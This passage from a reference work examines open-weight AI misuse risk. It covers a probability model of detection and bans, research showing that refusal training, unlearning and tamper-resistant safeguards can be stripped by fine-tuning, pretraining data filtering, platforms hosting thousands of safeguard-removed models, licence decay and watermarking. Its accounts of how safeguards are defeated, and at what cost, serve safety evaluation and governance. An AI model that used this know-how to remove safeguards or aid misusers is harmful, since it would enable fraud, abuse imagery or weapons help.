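A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence that misuse is rare for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Suppose ten serious incidents occur, and the developer has a 30% chance of hearing about each. The chance that it hears of none is under 3%, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer than ten. If the chance of hearing about each incident is only 1%, the developer will hear of none about 90% of the time, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence that there were fewer than ten. The developer can't conclude that misuse is common either,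 because it would also receive no reports if there were no misuse.

Some harms can be discovered without logs. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If the images circulate, investigators can find them no matter where the model ran. Fraud victims may notice the missing money and complain to their bank. But if someone uses a model to plan an attack and then gives up, outsiders may have nothing to find.

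Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning goes slightly too far. Many people would notice a catastrophe whether or not the developer had logs, so the absence of one suggests that existing models have not made such attacks easy. It is much weaker evidence about smaller harms, failed attempts or the next, stronger model. More worryingly, they also wrote that people may discover that a model has passed a dangerous threshold only after someone has released and misused it.

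This also weakens the case for learning from one release before making the next. If a developer publishes a model and hears of no serious misuse for a year, that is weak grounds for publishing a stronger one unless the developer has some independent way of finding misuse.

### What repeated attempts add up to

A simple calculation shows how much difference detection can make. It is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are not measurements.

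Suppose a person keeps asking a hosted model for harmful help. Each attempt succeeds with probability s. The provider detects each attempt with probability d, independently of whether it succeeds, and closes the account immediately after a detection. A successful attempt still counts if it is detected, because the person already has the answer.

Let P be the chance of at least one success before the ban. The person succeeds at the first attempt with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − d), the person fails but escapes detection, and can try again with the same chance P as before. So:

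P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives:

P = s/(s + d − sd)

The expected number of successes is s/d, because the account lasts for 1/d attempts on average and a share s of them succeed.

With s = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the account lasts for 20 attempts on average. The person has about a 0.168 chance of succeeding at least once and can expect 0.2 successes. If the person uses five identities in succession, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − (1 − 0.168)⁵, or about 0.60, and the expected number to 1.0.

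The developer detects nothing on a private copy, so d = 0 and no ban stops the attempts. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, one identity | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Hosted model, five identities in succession | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Private copy, 500 attempts | 0.99 | 5 |

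How much a ban helps depends on the kind of harm. A fraud gang needs a steady supply of successes, since each usable script may bring in more victims. If the gang makes 500 attempts on a private copy, its expected number of successes is 5. If it uses a provider that bans it once and keeps it out, that number falls to 0.2, a 25-fold reduction.

Other people need only one success, such as learning a missing step in making a weapon. One permanent ban reduces their chance of success from 0.99 to 0.17, but only to 0.60 if they can return under four more names. The ban helps only if it comes before the first success, because someone who already has the answer no longer needs the account. Warning the authorities could still help then, but only if the provider knows who the person is.

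So far the calculation has used the same s for both kinds of model, which overstates how well the safeguards work on a private copy. An attempt on the hosted model succeeds only if the model complies, the filter misses the exchange, and the answer is good enough to use. If the probabilities of these are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, their product is the original s of 0.01.

A user running a private copy can leave out the filter, which raises s to 0.05. They can also remove the trained refusal, which raises s to 0.5. Only the quality of the answers then limits them, and five attempts give a 97% chance of success. Detection would hardly help at that point, because even if a hosting company detected 5% of attempts, the user would have a 95% chance of succeeding before the first ban. Detection protects best when good prevention forces people to make many attempts.

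For a rough comparison with real systems, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would get through about 7% of the time. With d = 0.05, such an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting through before a ban. But success as defined here also requires a useful answer, and most misusers are less skilled than the attackers in these tests.

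The assumption of independence ignores differences between people. Suppose 90 of 100 misusers are unskilled and never succeed, while the other ten are skilled and succeed in one attempt out of ten. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.01. The skilled misusers are also harder to detect, because a convincing cover story can mislead both the model and the analyst, as GTG-1002's claim to be testing defences did for a time. If the provider detects 1% of skilled misusers' attempts, each of them has about a 0.92 chance of succeeding before being banned.

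About nine of these 100 people would then succeed on the hosted model, and ten would succeed on private copies after 500 attempts each. The simple formula had predicted 17 and 99. Detection would stop hardly anyone in this group from succeeding once, but it would cut each skilled person's expected successes from 50 to ten. For harms that take only one success, losing detection therefore matters less if skilled people cause most of them, and more if moderately capable people who need many attempts cause a large share.

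Attempts by the same person are not independent either. If a request fails because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, repeating it 500 times won't help, so the figure of 0.99 may be far too high. If a wording works once, it will probably work again. The five identities also aren't independent, because the person learns from each ban and the provider learns what to look for.

The calculation also assumes that a ban is immediate, but investigations can take days or weeks. If the person in the first example can make another 20 attempts before the account closes, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.17 to about 0.32. But the formula also leaves out that a provider that finds a successful attempt can improve its filter and lower s for everyone who tries the same thing later. The developer of an open-weight model cannot lower s on the copies that misusers already have, and better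 techniques may raise it.

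## Safeguards built into the weights before release

When someone runs a private copy without the developer's filter, the remaining safeguards are trained refusal and gaps in the model's knowledge.

Most users of a hosted model can only try to get past its built-in safeguards by rewording their prompts. People who have the weights can also train the model further. A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to survive training by people who want to remove it and by people who only want to adapt the model to their work.

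### Refusal training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to make it a useful assistant. Refusal training is part of this later stage. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it also refuses similar requests it has not seen before.

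This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can undo refusal training cheaply.

Refusal can also weaken by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that training models on harmless text made them more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A firm that trains a model on its own customer letters may never notice the change, because its staff don't send such requests.

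### How the gap grows with model size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared intact models with copies whose safeguards they had removed, to measure how much refusal training restrains a model. They tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

The "safety gap" is the difference between the estimated amount of dangerous help a model would provide when stripped of its safeguards and when intact. Each estimate multiplies the model's willingness to help by its knowledge. Willingness is how often the model complied when asked 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Knowledge is its score on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects.

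Most models with their safeguards intact answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while copies with the safeguards removed answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

The gap therefore widens with size. If every model went from 5% to 95% compliance, the gap would be about 0.50 (0.90 × 0.55) for the smallest Llama model and about 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85) for the largest. These figures use the ends of the reported ranges, not the measured result for each model.

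With their safeguards in place, the models looked about equally safe at every size, so a developer that tests only the intact model will miss how the danger grows with size once the safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

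The measure is crude. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so even a model with no relevant knowledge could show a gap of more than 0.2. Answering such questions is also much easier than guiding somebody through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues add that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. But the pattern makes sense, since removing refusal exposes whatever knowledge the model has, and larger models have more. Larger size also doesn't seem to make the safeguards harder to remove. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 and 70 billion weights about as vulnerable as models with 8 billion.

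### Whom a removable safeguard still deters

Refusal training may still be useful, because most people use a model without modifying it. Someone who asks on impulse for a message to frighten a former partner may give up after a refusal. A firm that keeps the developer's filter switched on, such as the maker of a homework helper, will normally keep the refusals too. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish this average-case safety from worst-case security, which requires a safeguard to hold against every adversary.

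Built-in safeguards deter fewer people once someone else has removed them. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A casual misuser who can find one of these modified models only needs to know how to run it.

How well refusal training still deters misuse depends on the harm. A person acting in anger may not bother to look for another model. A fraud gang can use a suitable copy for months once it finds one, so a refusal delays it by an afternoon. Somebody prepared to spend months on a biological weapon is unlikely to stop at a refusal either. Without logs, the developer can't check any of this. It can reasonably expect refusal training to reduce accidents and impulsive misuse, but not planned misuse.

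### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. The developer collects text on subjects it wants to remove, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and text on other subjects it wants to keep. Further training then disrupts the model's internal processing of the first set while preserving its performance on everything else. If this works, a person who gets past the model's refusals still can't get useful information from it on the removed subjects.

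Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for attempts to undo such a safeguard. The developer simulates these attempts during training and adjusts the weights to make them less effective. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a prominent version called TAR, and claimed that it was the first method to withstand rigorous tests set by its developers and that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of further training. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.

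In December 2024 Qi and colleagues published a re-examination of TAR and a similar method called RepNoise. They kept to the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed to resist, and mostly used the developers' own models and software. They found several ways in which such tests can mislead:

- **Too few runs.** Further training has a random element. TAR's developers had reported that one of three attacks partly succeeded and the other two failed. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each brought accuracy on biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. Random guessing gives 25%. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so they were plausible, but a misuser can repeat an attack until it works. If an attack succeeds one time in five, five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success.
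- **One question format.** An early version of TAR scored no better than chance in the standard test. Its accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues laid out the questions differently and read its full answers, without changing the weights at all.
- **Averages.** TAR's developers reported its mean result against 28 simulated adversaries, 20 of which were variations on one approach. A misuser would choose whichever variation worked best.
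- **Missed side effects.** A later version of TAR fixed the problem with question formats but became overcautious about harmless biology. It also did worse on a range of ordinary tasks.

Qi and colleagues also trained the protected models on text that contained none of the supposedly forgotten information, and much of the lost ability came back. They argued that the new text could not have taught the models this knowledge, so TAR and RepNoise had made it harder to reach without removing it.

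These results concerned two early methods, and developers have since proposed many more. Hossain and colleagues tested whether any had solved the problem by subjecting 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering. For each combination they tried 40 settings and chose the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes account of whether an answer is specific and convincing.

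TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model answered about 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Part of that drop occurred because the defended model failed to use the requested answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

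Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. The best result came from a carefully tuned defence that cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tamper-resistant training may therefore protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but Hossain and colleagues found nothing that would stop a determined person. Their main tests covered models with up to 8 billion weights, and they studied only whether models refuse, not models that lack the knowledge to answer.

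Casper and colleagues reached a similar view from earlier research. Developers of a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests, the best methods hold for only several hundred training steps.

### *Deep Ignorance* and filtered training data

A developer can instead remove text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns about that subject. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then teach it to the model, which is harder than recovering something the model already knows.

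In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. The researchers came from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered data as a comparison.

The filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, which the researchers had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that could help somebody make a weapon. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small language model could then read the rest and separate documents about dangerous biology from those that only used some of the same words. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train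 the main model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main part of pretraining, they dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the second stage only for the last 50 billion tokens of one version, where it kept some harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they also prepared a set without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, and no better than chance in one format. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

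At this point filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

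Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking. Filtering passed the kind of test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching a model false facts about biological threats, but this added no clear protection and often raised the model's score.

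The models were weak even for their size, and the researchers had not trained them as assistants. They stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the biology questions. Results from such models may not carry over to leading ones. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how a developer filters the data. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters for outsiders to explain why the results differ.

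### Filtering larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering worked better in larger models, across a range of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. This trend matters because the safety gap is widest in large models. The models they tested were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

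One study compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. The finer filter did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, and both filters became more effective as the models grew. With the finer filter, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The finer filter also withstood malicious fine-tuning about ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

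A developer can combine filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models with the finer filter learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. This is evidence against the objection that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites another experiment that found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights. The strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so a very large model might learn something from a few documents that slip through the filter that a small one would miss. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need stricter filters.

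*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with filtering training data as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that its filter has failed, and then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Dangerous text supplied by the user

O'Brien and colleagues also found that models without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them from a supplied text. The test had 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers.

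Circuit breaking helped when the user supplied dangerous text, because it also disrupted the model's processing of that text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with filtering of the training data. But none of their models withstood an attack that used both supplied text and malicious fine-tuning.

This weakness matters less if the user already has all the information they need. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. But a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to understand them, and a model connected to a search engine might help with both. A filtered model might be worse at this than an unfiltered one, just as a person without training in biology is worse at searching the scientific literature. Filtering probably offers the most protection when the dangerous information is hard to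 find or needs a lot of interpretation. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences for open weights, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

The provider of a hosted model can make use of the same weakness. It could offer everyone a filtered model and give only vetted scientists a connection to a database of the missing material. With an open-weight model, anyone can connect any database they choose.

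### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Much dangerous biology fits this description. A model won't infer on its own which mutations let a particular virus spread between mammals, and few non-specialists need to know. A developer can therefore leave this material out of the training data without making the model much worse at other tasks, such as writing letters or explaining photosynthesis.

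Cyber offence is different because much of the skill is ordinary programming. Suppose a web shop asks customers to type their names into a form and its software passes the text straight to its database. An attacker can then type a command instead of a name and read other customers' records. A programmer has to understand this attack to prevent it, so removing every discussion of such flaws from a model's training data would make the model write less secure software.

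Even filtering the training data might not remove a model's ability to find software flaws. From harmless code, a model can learn to read a program, predict what it will do with unusual input and write another program to test the prediction, which is most of what it needs to find flaws. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security among the open questions about filtering. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data.

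Filtering is even less useful against fraud. Scammers posing as a bank need polite, convincing messages, and a model that cannot write those is of little use to anyone. Filtering also does not reliably change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

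Some of the biology that could be misused is also needed by vaccine researchers, so a model trained without it is less useful to them. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a narrow topic alone has also worked less well than filtering out a whole field, so a developer may have to remove more legitimate virology than it would like.

Some models work with biological sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites evidence that people can restore some potentially dangerous abilities by training Evo 2 on the missing genomes. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the filter's effect remained after this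 training.

### Skills in a part that the developer withholds

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vetted scientists. Researchers are working on a way to avoid this. During pretraining, they steer what the model learns from text on a chosen subject, such as virology, into a small, separate group of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the copy it publishes and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

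This gives the developer two models from one training run, which the protein study notes as an advantage over filtering. Labelling mistakes may also do less harm than they do with filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. If a few virology papers are missed in labelling, the model may still store what it learns from them in the virology part, because that part already processes similar text.

Like a filtered model, the published model has to withstand further training and supplied text. A risk specific to this method is that some of the knowledge may end up in the published weights. The method is no easier to apply to hacking, because deleting the part with the hacking skills might also remove much of the model's programming ability. The developer must also protect the complete version from theft, because a leak would permanently undo the separation.

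### Measuring tamper resistance

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of further training it survives, but the amount of text in a step varies. In *Deep Ignorance*, each training step used a batch of 16 texts of up to 2,048 tokens. At that size, 305 million tokens take about 9,300 steps. With 64 texts in each batch, the same material would take about 2,300. A claim that a safeguard survives 5,000 steps therefore means little without the batch size and the type of text.

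The amount of data is a better guide to the work involved, if the quality is comparable. A thousand pages by an expert may teach a model more than a million pages of loosely related text. O'Brien and colleagues used relevant scientific documents, but someone with better material might have needed less.

The longest training runs against the filtered models took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100, assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars. Computing costs this low would not deter anyone with a serious plan.

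Suitable data could cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues report that the collection they used, together with its related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that a misuser might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and that dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used. The difficulty of obtaining this data may be the strongest barrier that filtering creates, but nobody has measured it well. It also lasts only until someone obtains the data and publishes either the data or the retrained model for others to download.

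Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make limited claims about their safeguards, as makers of burglar-resistant safes do. One standard rating means an expert with a specified set of common tools needs at least 15 minutes to open the safe. A developer could report that its model withstood certain kinds of tampering by someone with a given budget and dataset. Such a claim would be narrow enough for outsiders to check.

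No test can show that a safeguard will hold against everyone, because an unsuccessful attack proves only that one method failed with the settings used. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other methods would probably have got more out of their filtered models. Tests before release also can't include methods that nobody has invented yet.

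## Controls that other parties can still apply

Someone misusing a model whose safeguards have been removed may still need a website to download it from, a company to run it, and a bank, laboratory supplier or social network to do harm through. Each can see part of the scheme and refuse to help. If they do so reliably, they provide a defence after release in addition to the safeguards in the weights.

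Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* grew out of a workshop the non-profit held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024. It sorts 15 measures into prevention, detection and response, and considers which fall to developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application makers. For example, to limit sexual images of people who never consented, a developer can screen its training data, a hosting service can remove models made for the purpose, and a social network can stop the images from spreading. Partnership on AI also warns that when so many parties share a task, it may be left undone.

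### Platforms that distribute weights

Hugging Face can see which models people upload, how they describe them and which earlier model they say they started from. It can delete a page, close an account or make people accept conditions before they download a model, but it cannot see what anyone does with the model afterwards.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a report for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) writes that the platform's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In July 2026, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a similar figure of over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

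In early October, Hugging Face took down a derivative of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its creator explicitly marketed for offensive cyber work. Several of the same creator's other models stayed online, including another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards, which people could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders' models marketed for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left the others up.

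The policy depends on what a model is designed for, which is hard to judge. A model that never refuses requests can help a security firm test its own network or help a thief break into someone else's. But if the platform acts only on a model's stated purpose, an uploader can keep the same weights online by changing the description. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the resulting models to everyone.

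Hugging Face could find such models without relying on their descriptions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) presents a method that starts from a few known examples and follows the recorded links between models and the datasets used to train them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) credits this work with identifying 11,000 models. The small number of known removals therefore probably reflects what Hugging Face chooses to allow more than what it can find.

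Removing a model from its original page may leave copies available elsewhere. The security company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Most people who publish originals do not make these copies, and some copies are on other sites. After the count, an account that had published 936 of them disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of its models remain available. The totals are rough because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the pages and did not check the results against human judgement.

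Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, while more than 1,000 accounts published originals. A platform would therefore reduce the supply more by acting against the main copiers than by pursuing each original. However, others might take over the copying, since much of it is automated.

Strict rules on one platform can also lead users to move models to another. Payment processors have no control over a model's weights, but their pressure led Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to announce in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Users organised to save these models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When reporters sent Hugging Face a list of examples, it removed some but did not ban the prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's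 *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

### Companies that run models for others

Every request and answer passes through a hosting company's machines, so the company could monitor use much as the developer of a hosted model does, though it might not.

Hugging Face also runs models through Spaces, where people can try tools that others have built. In summer 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven produced an undressed version in response to a simple request. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that only 3% of all the Spaces AI Forensics audited had any moderation of their output. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. But IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake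 Nudes* reports that AI Forensics' lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said the platform itself applied no safeguards and left them to each tool's developer. He said most developers added none.

AI Forensics, a small organisation, also set up dummy tools that recorded requests without producing images. Within a week it had received 1,081 submissions, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% appeared to involve minors. Detection remains possible after a model's release as long as people send their requests to someone else's server and the server's owner looks at them.

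Some hosts use a lack of safeguards as a selling point. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model without safeguards and charges for access to it. In September 2026, SC Media reported on another company, whose co-founder wants to help defenders imitate attackers quickly. The company lets customers set their own limits on what the model will do, but at the time of the report it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

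AI Forensics studied image tools on one platform, so its 3% figure is a poor guide to companies that sell text models to businesses. There is little public evidence about how well those companies monitor for misuse. A careful misuser needs only one host that doesn't monitor. But many of the requests AI Forensics recorded were blunt, which suggests that plenty of misusers are not careful, and a host that monitors could catch them.

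### Kimi K3 and the cost of a private copy

Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, on at least 64 accelerators (specialised processors for large AI models). Assuming each rents for $3 an hour, 64 would cost $192 an hour, or about $138,000 for a month of continuous use. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will find it far cheaper to pay a hosting company for each request, and that company could log those requests.

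Cost is a weaker barrier to short projects, since eight hours on 64 accelerators would cost about $1,500 at the same rate. A company that rents out machines knows who pays and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally read what customers ask a model they have installed themselves. Someone with enough skill can therefore avoid most monitoring without buying any hardware. The barrier works best against people who want the strongest model but can't set it up.

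Compression lowers the cost further by reducing the memory needed to hold a model's weights. Each weight often takes up 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, a model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Storing each weight in four bits instead reduces this to 500 gigabytes, which fits on seven accelerators, though the model's answers may get worse. The same compression shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to four, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

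Many of the available models without safeguards are already small. In 10a Labs' collection, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights. People can also train a small model to imitate a large one, so some of Kimi K3's abilities may reach personal computers even if Kimi K3 itself does not. A small derivative won't match the full model, so the hardware barrier still delays people who need the best available abilities, but it does little against a fraud gang that only needs convincing text messages.

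*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should regulate hardware, because weights are files that spread instantly, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can find. It also proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harm. To prevent political abuse of chip-level controls, it recommends that several countries approve their use and that independent groups audit them. Such controls could reach a cluster that runs Kimi K3, but extending them to a laptop that runs a four-gigabyte model would mean controlling ordinary people's computers, which would be much harder to justify.

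Developers could instead encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised party unlocks it. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of the strongest models. Encryption would also take away some of the independence that people want from open weights.

### Licences and how they get lost

A developer can seldom trace breaches of its licence once a model is public, and many models have no enforceable restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, a common licence, grants rights so broad that they leave no room for rules on use. Of the models the paper covers, 17.8% have custom licences that include such rules. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that licences with use policies have been replacing fully permissive ones by share of downloads.

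The release of Apertus, a Swiss open model, combines the two approaches. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the weights are released under Apache 2.0, but that people must agree to a separate acceptable use policy before downloading them, and that the site records their agreement. If the argument about Apache 2.0 is right, this policy may have little legal force. The record could still show that a particular person knew the rules, though not what anyone who later received a copy had agreed to.

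Restrictions also disappear as people build one model on another. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 public model pages collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. They extracted about 1.03 million links between models and their derivatives, and wrote a program to search each licence for limits on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences, the program found 91% of the licences that contained such limits, and 96% of the licences it flagged did contain them.

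They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models, up to ten steps away. The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, about 59% of descendants still have a visible restriction after one step, 35% after two and 7% after five.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether outsiders could tell from public information which rules applied to a model. They could for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon", because from there on there is too little public evidence to decide which rules apply to at least 80% of models.

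*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that only 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of modification, so the loss at the first round matters more in practice than the limit at the seventh.

Platforms could keep more of this information. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules that automatically copy restrictions from earlier models. Neither rule moved the horizon when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of the models with missing information, partly because many of these models had no labelled ancestor to copy from. A third rule required a declared licence and treated a model as restricted if nothing else was known. At 75% enforcement, this rule moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, although results varied widely between runs.

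The problem seems smaller in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues tracked licences in PyPI, a public library of Python programs, where each program lists the others it needs in machine-readable form. Restrictions weakened over the first two steps of dependency and then levelled off. The comparison is loose, however, because the study measured rules about sharing source code, not rules against harmful use.

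More restrictions disappear when developers turn models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) finds that licences written specifically for AI carry over to the application only 4.2% of the time. It advises owners to add contracts or controlled downloads if they need others to obey a licence.

The missing labels do most harm to companies that want to follow the rules and to platforms that need a reason to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes a case in which Hugging Face staff removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. They cited a clause against political use in the licence of one of the model's components. A licence can thus help a platform act when the developer has no technical control, but it can also be used to suppress political expression.

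### Watermarks and fingerprints

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. As the model chooses each word, software uses a secret key to make some words slightly more likely than others. If the key favours half of all words, about 100 words in a 200-word passage of ordinary text will be favoured. A detector with the key can count them, and a count of 140 would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such passages.

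People who run a model themselves can skip the step that adds a watermark, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build the watermark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing methods for doing so against four changes that people commonly make for legitimate reasons: compressing the weights, deleting some of them, merging several models into one, and further training. Most watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived them all. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive merging, including repeated merging. This is progress against one common cause of accidental loss, but deliberate removal is harder to withstand.

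Investigators would learn less from even a perfect watermark if the model were open-weight rather than hosted. The provider of a hosted model can search its logs for the marked text and perhaps find the account that requested it. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model normally gets the same weights, so the mark can identify the model but not the person who used it. The mark could still help a social network label machine-written posts, or researchers estimate how often people use a particular model for propaganda.

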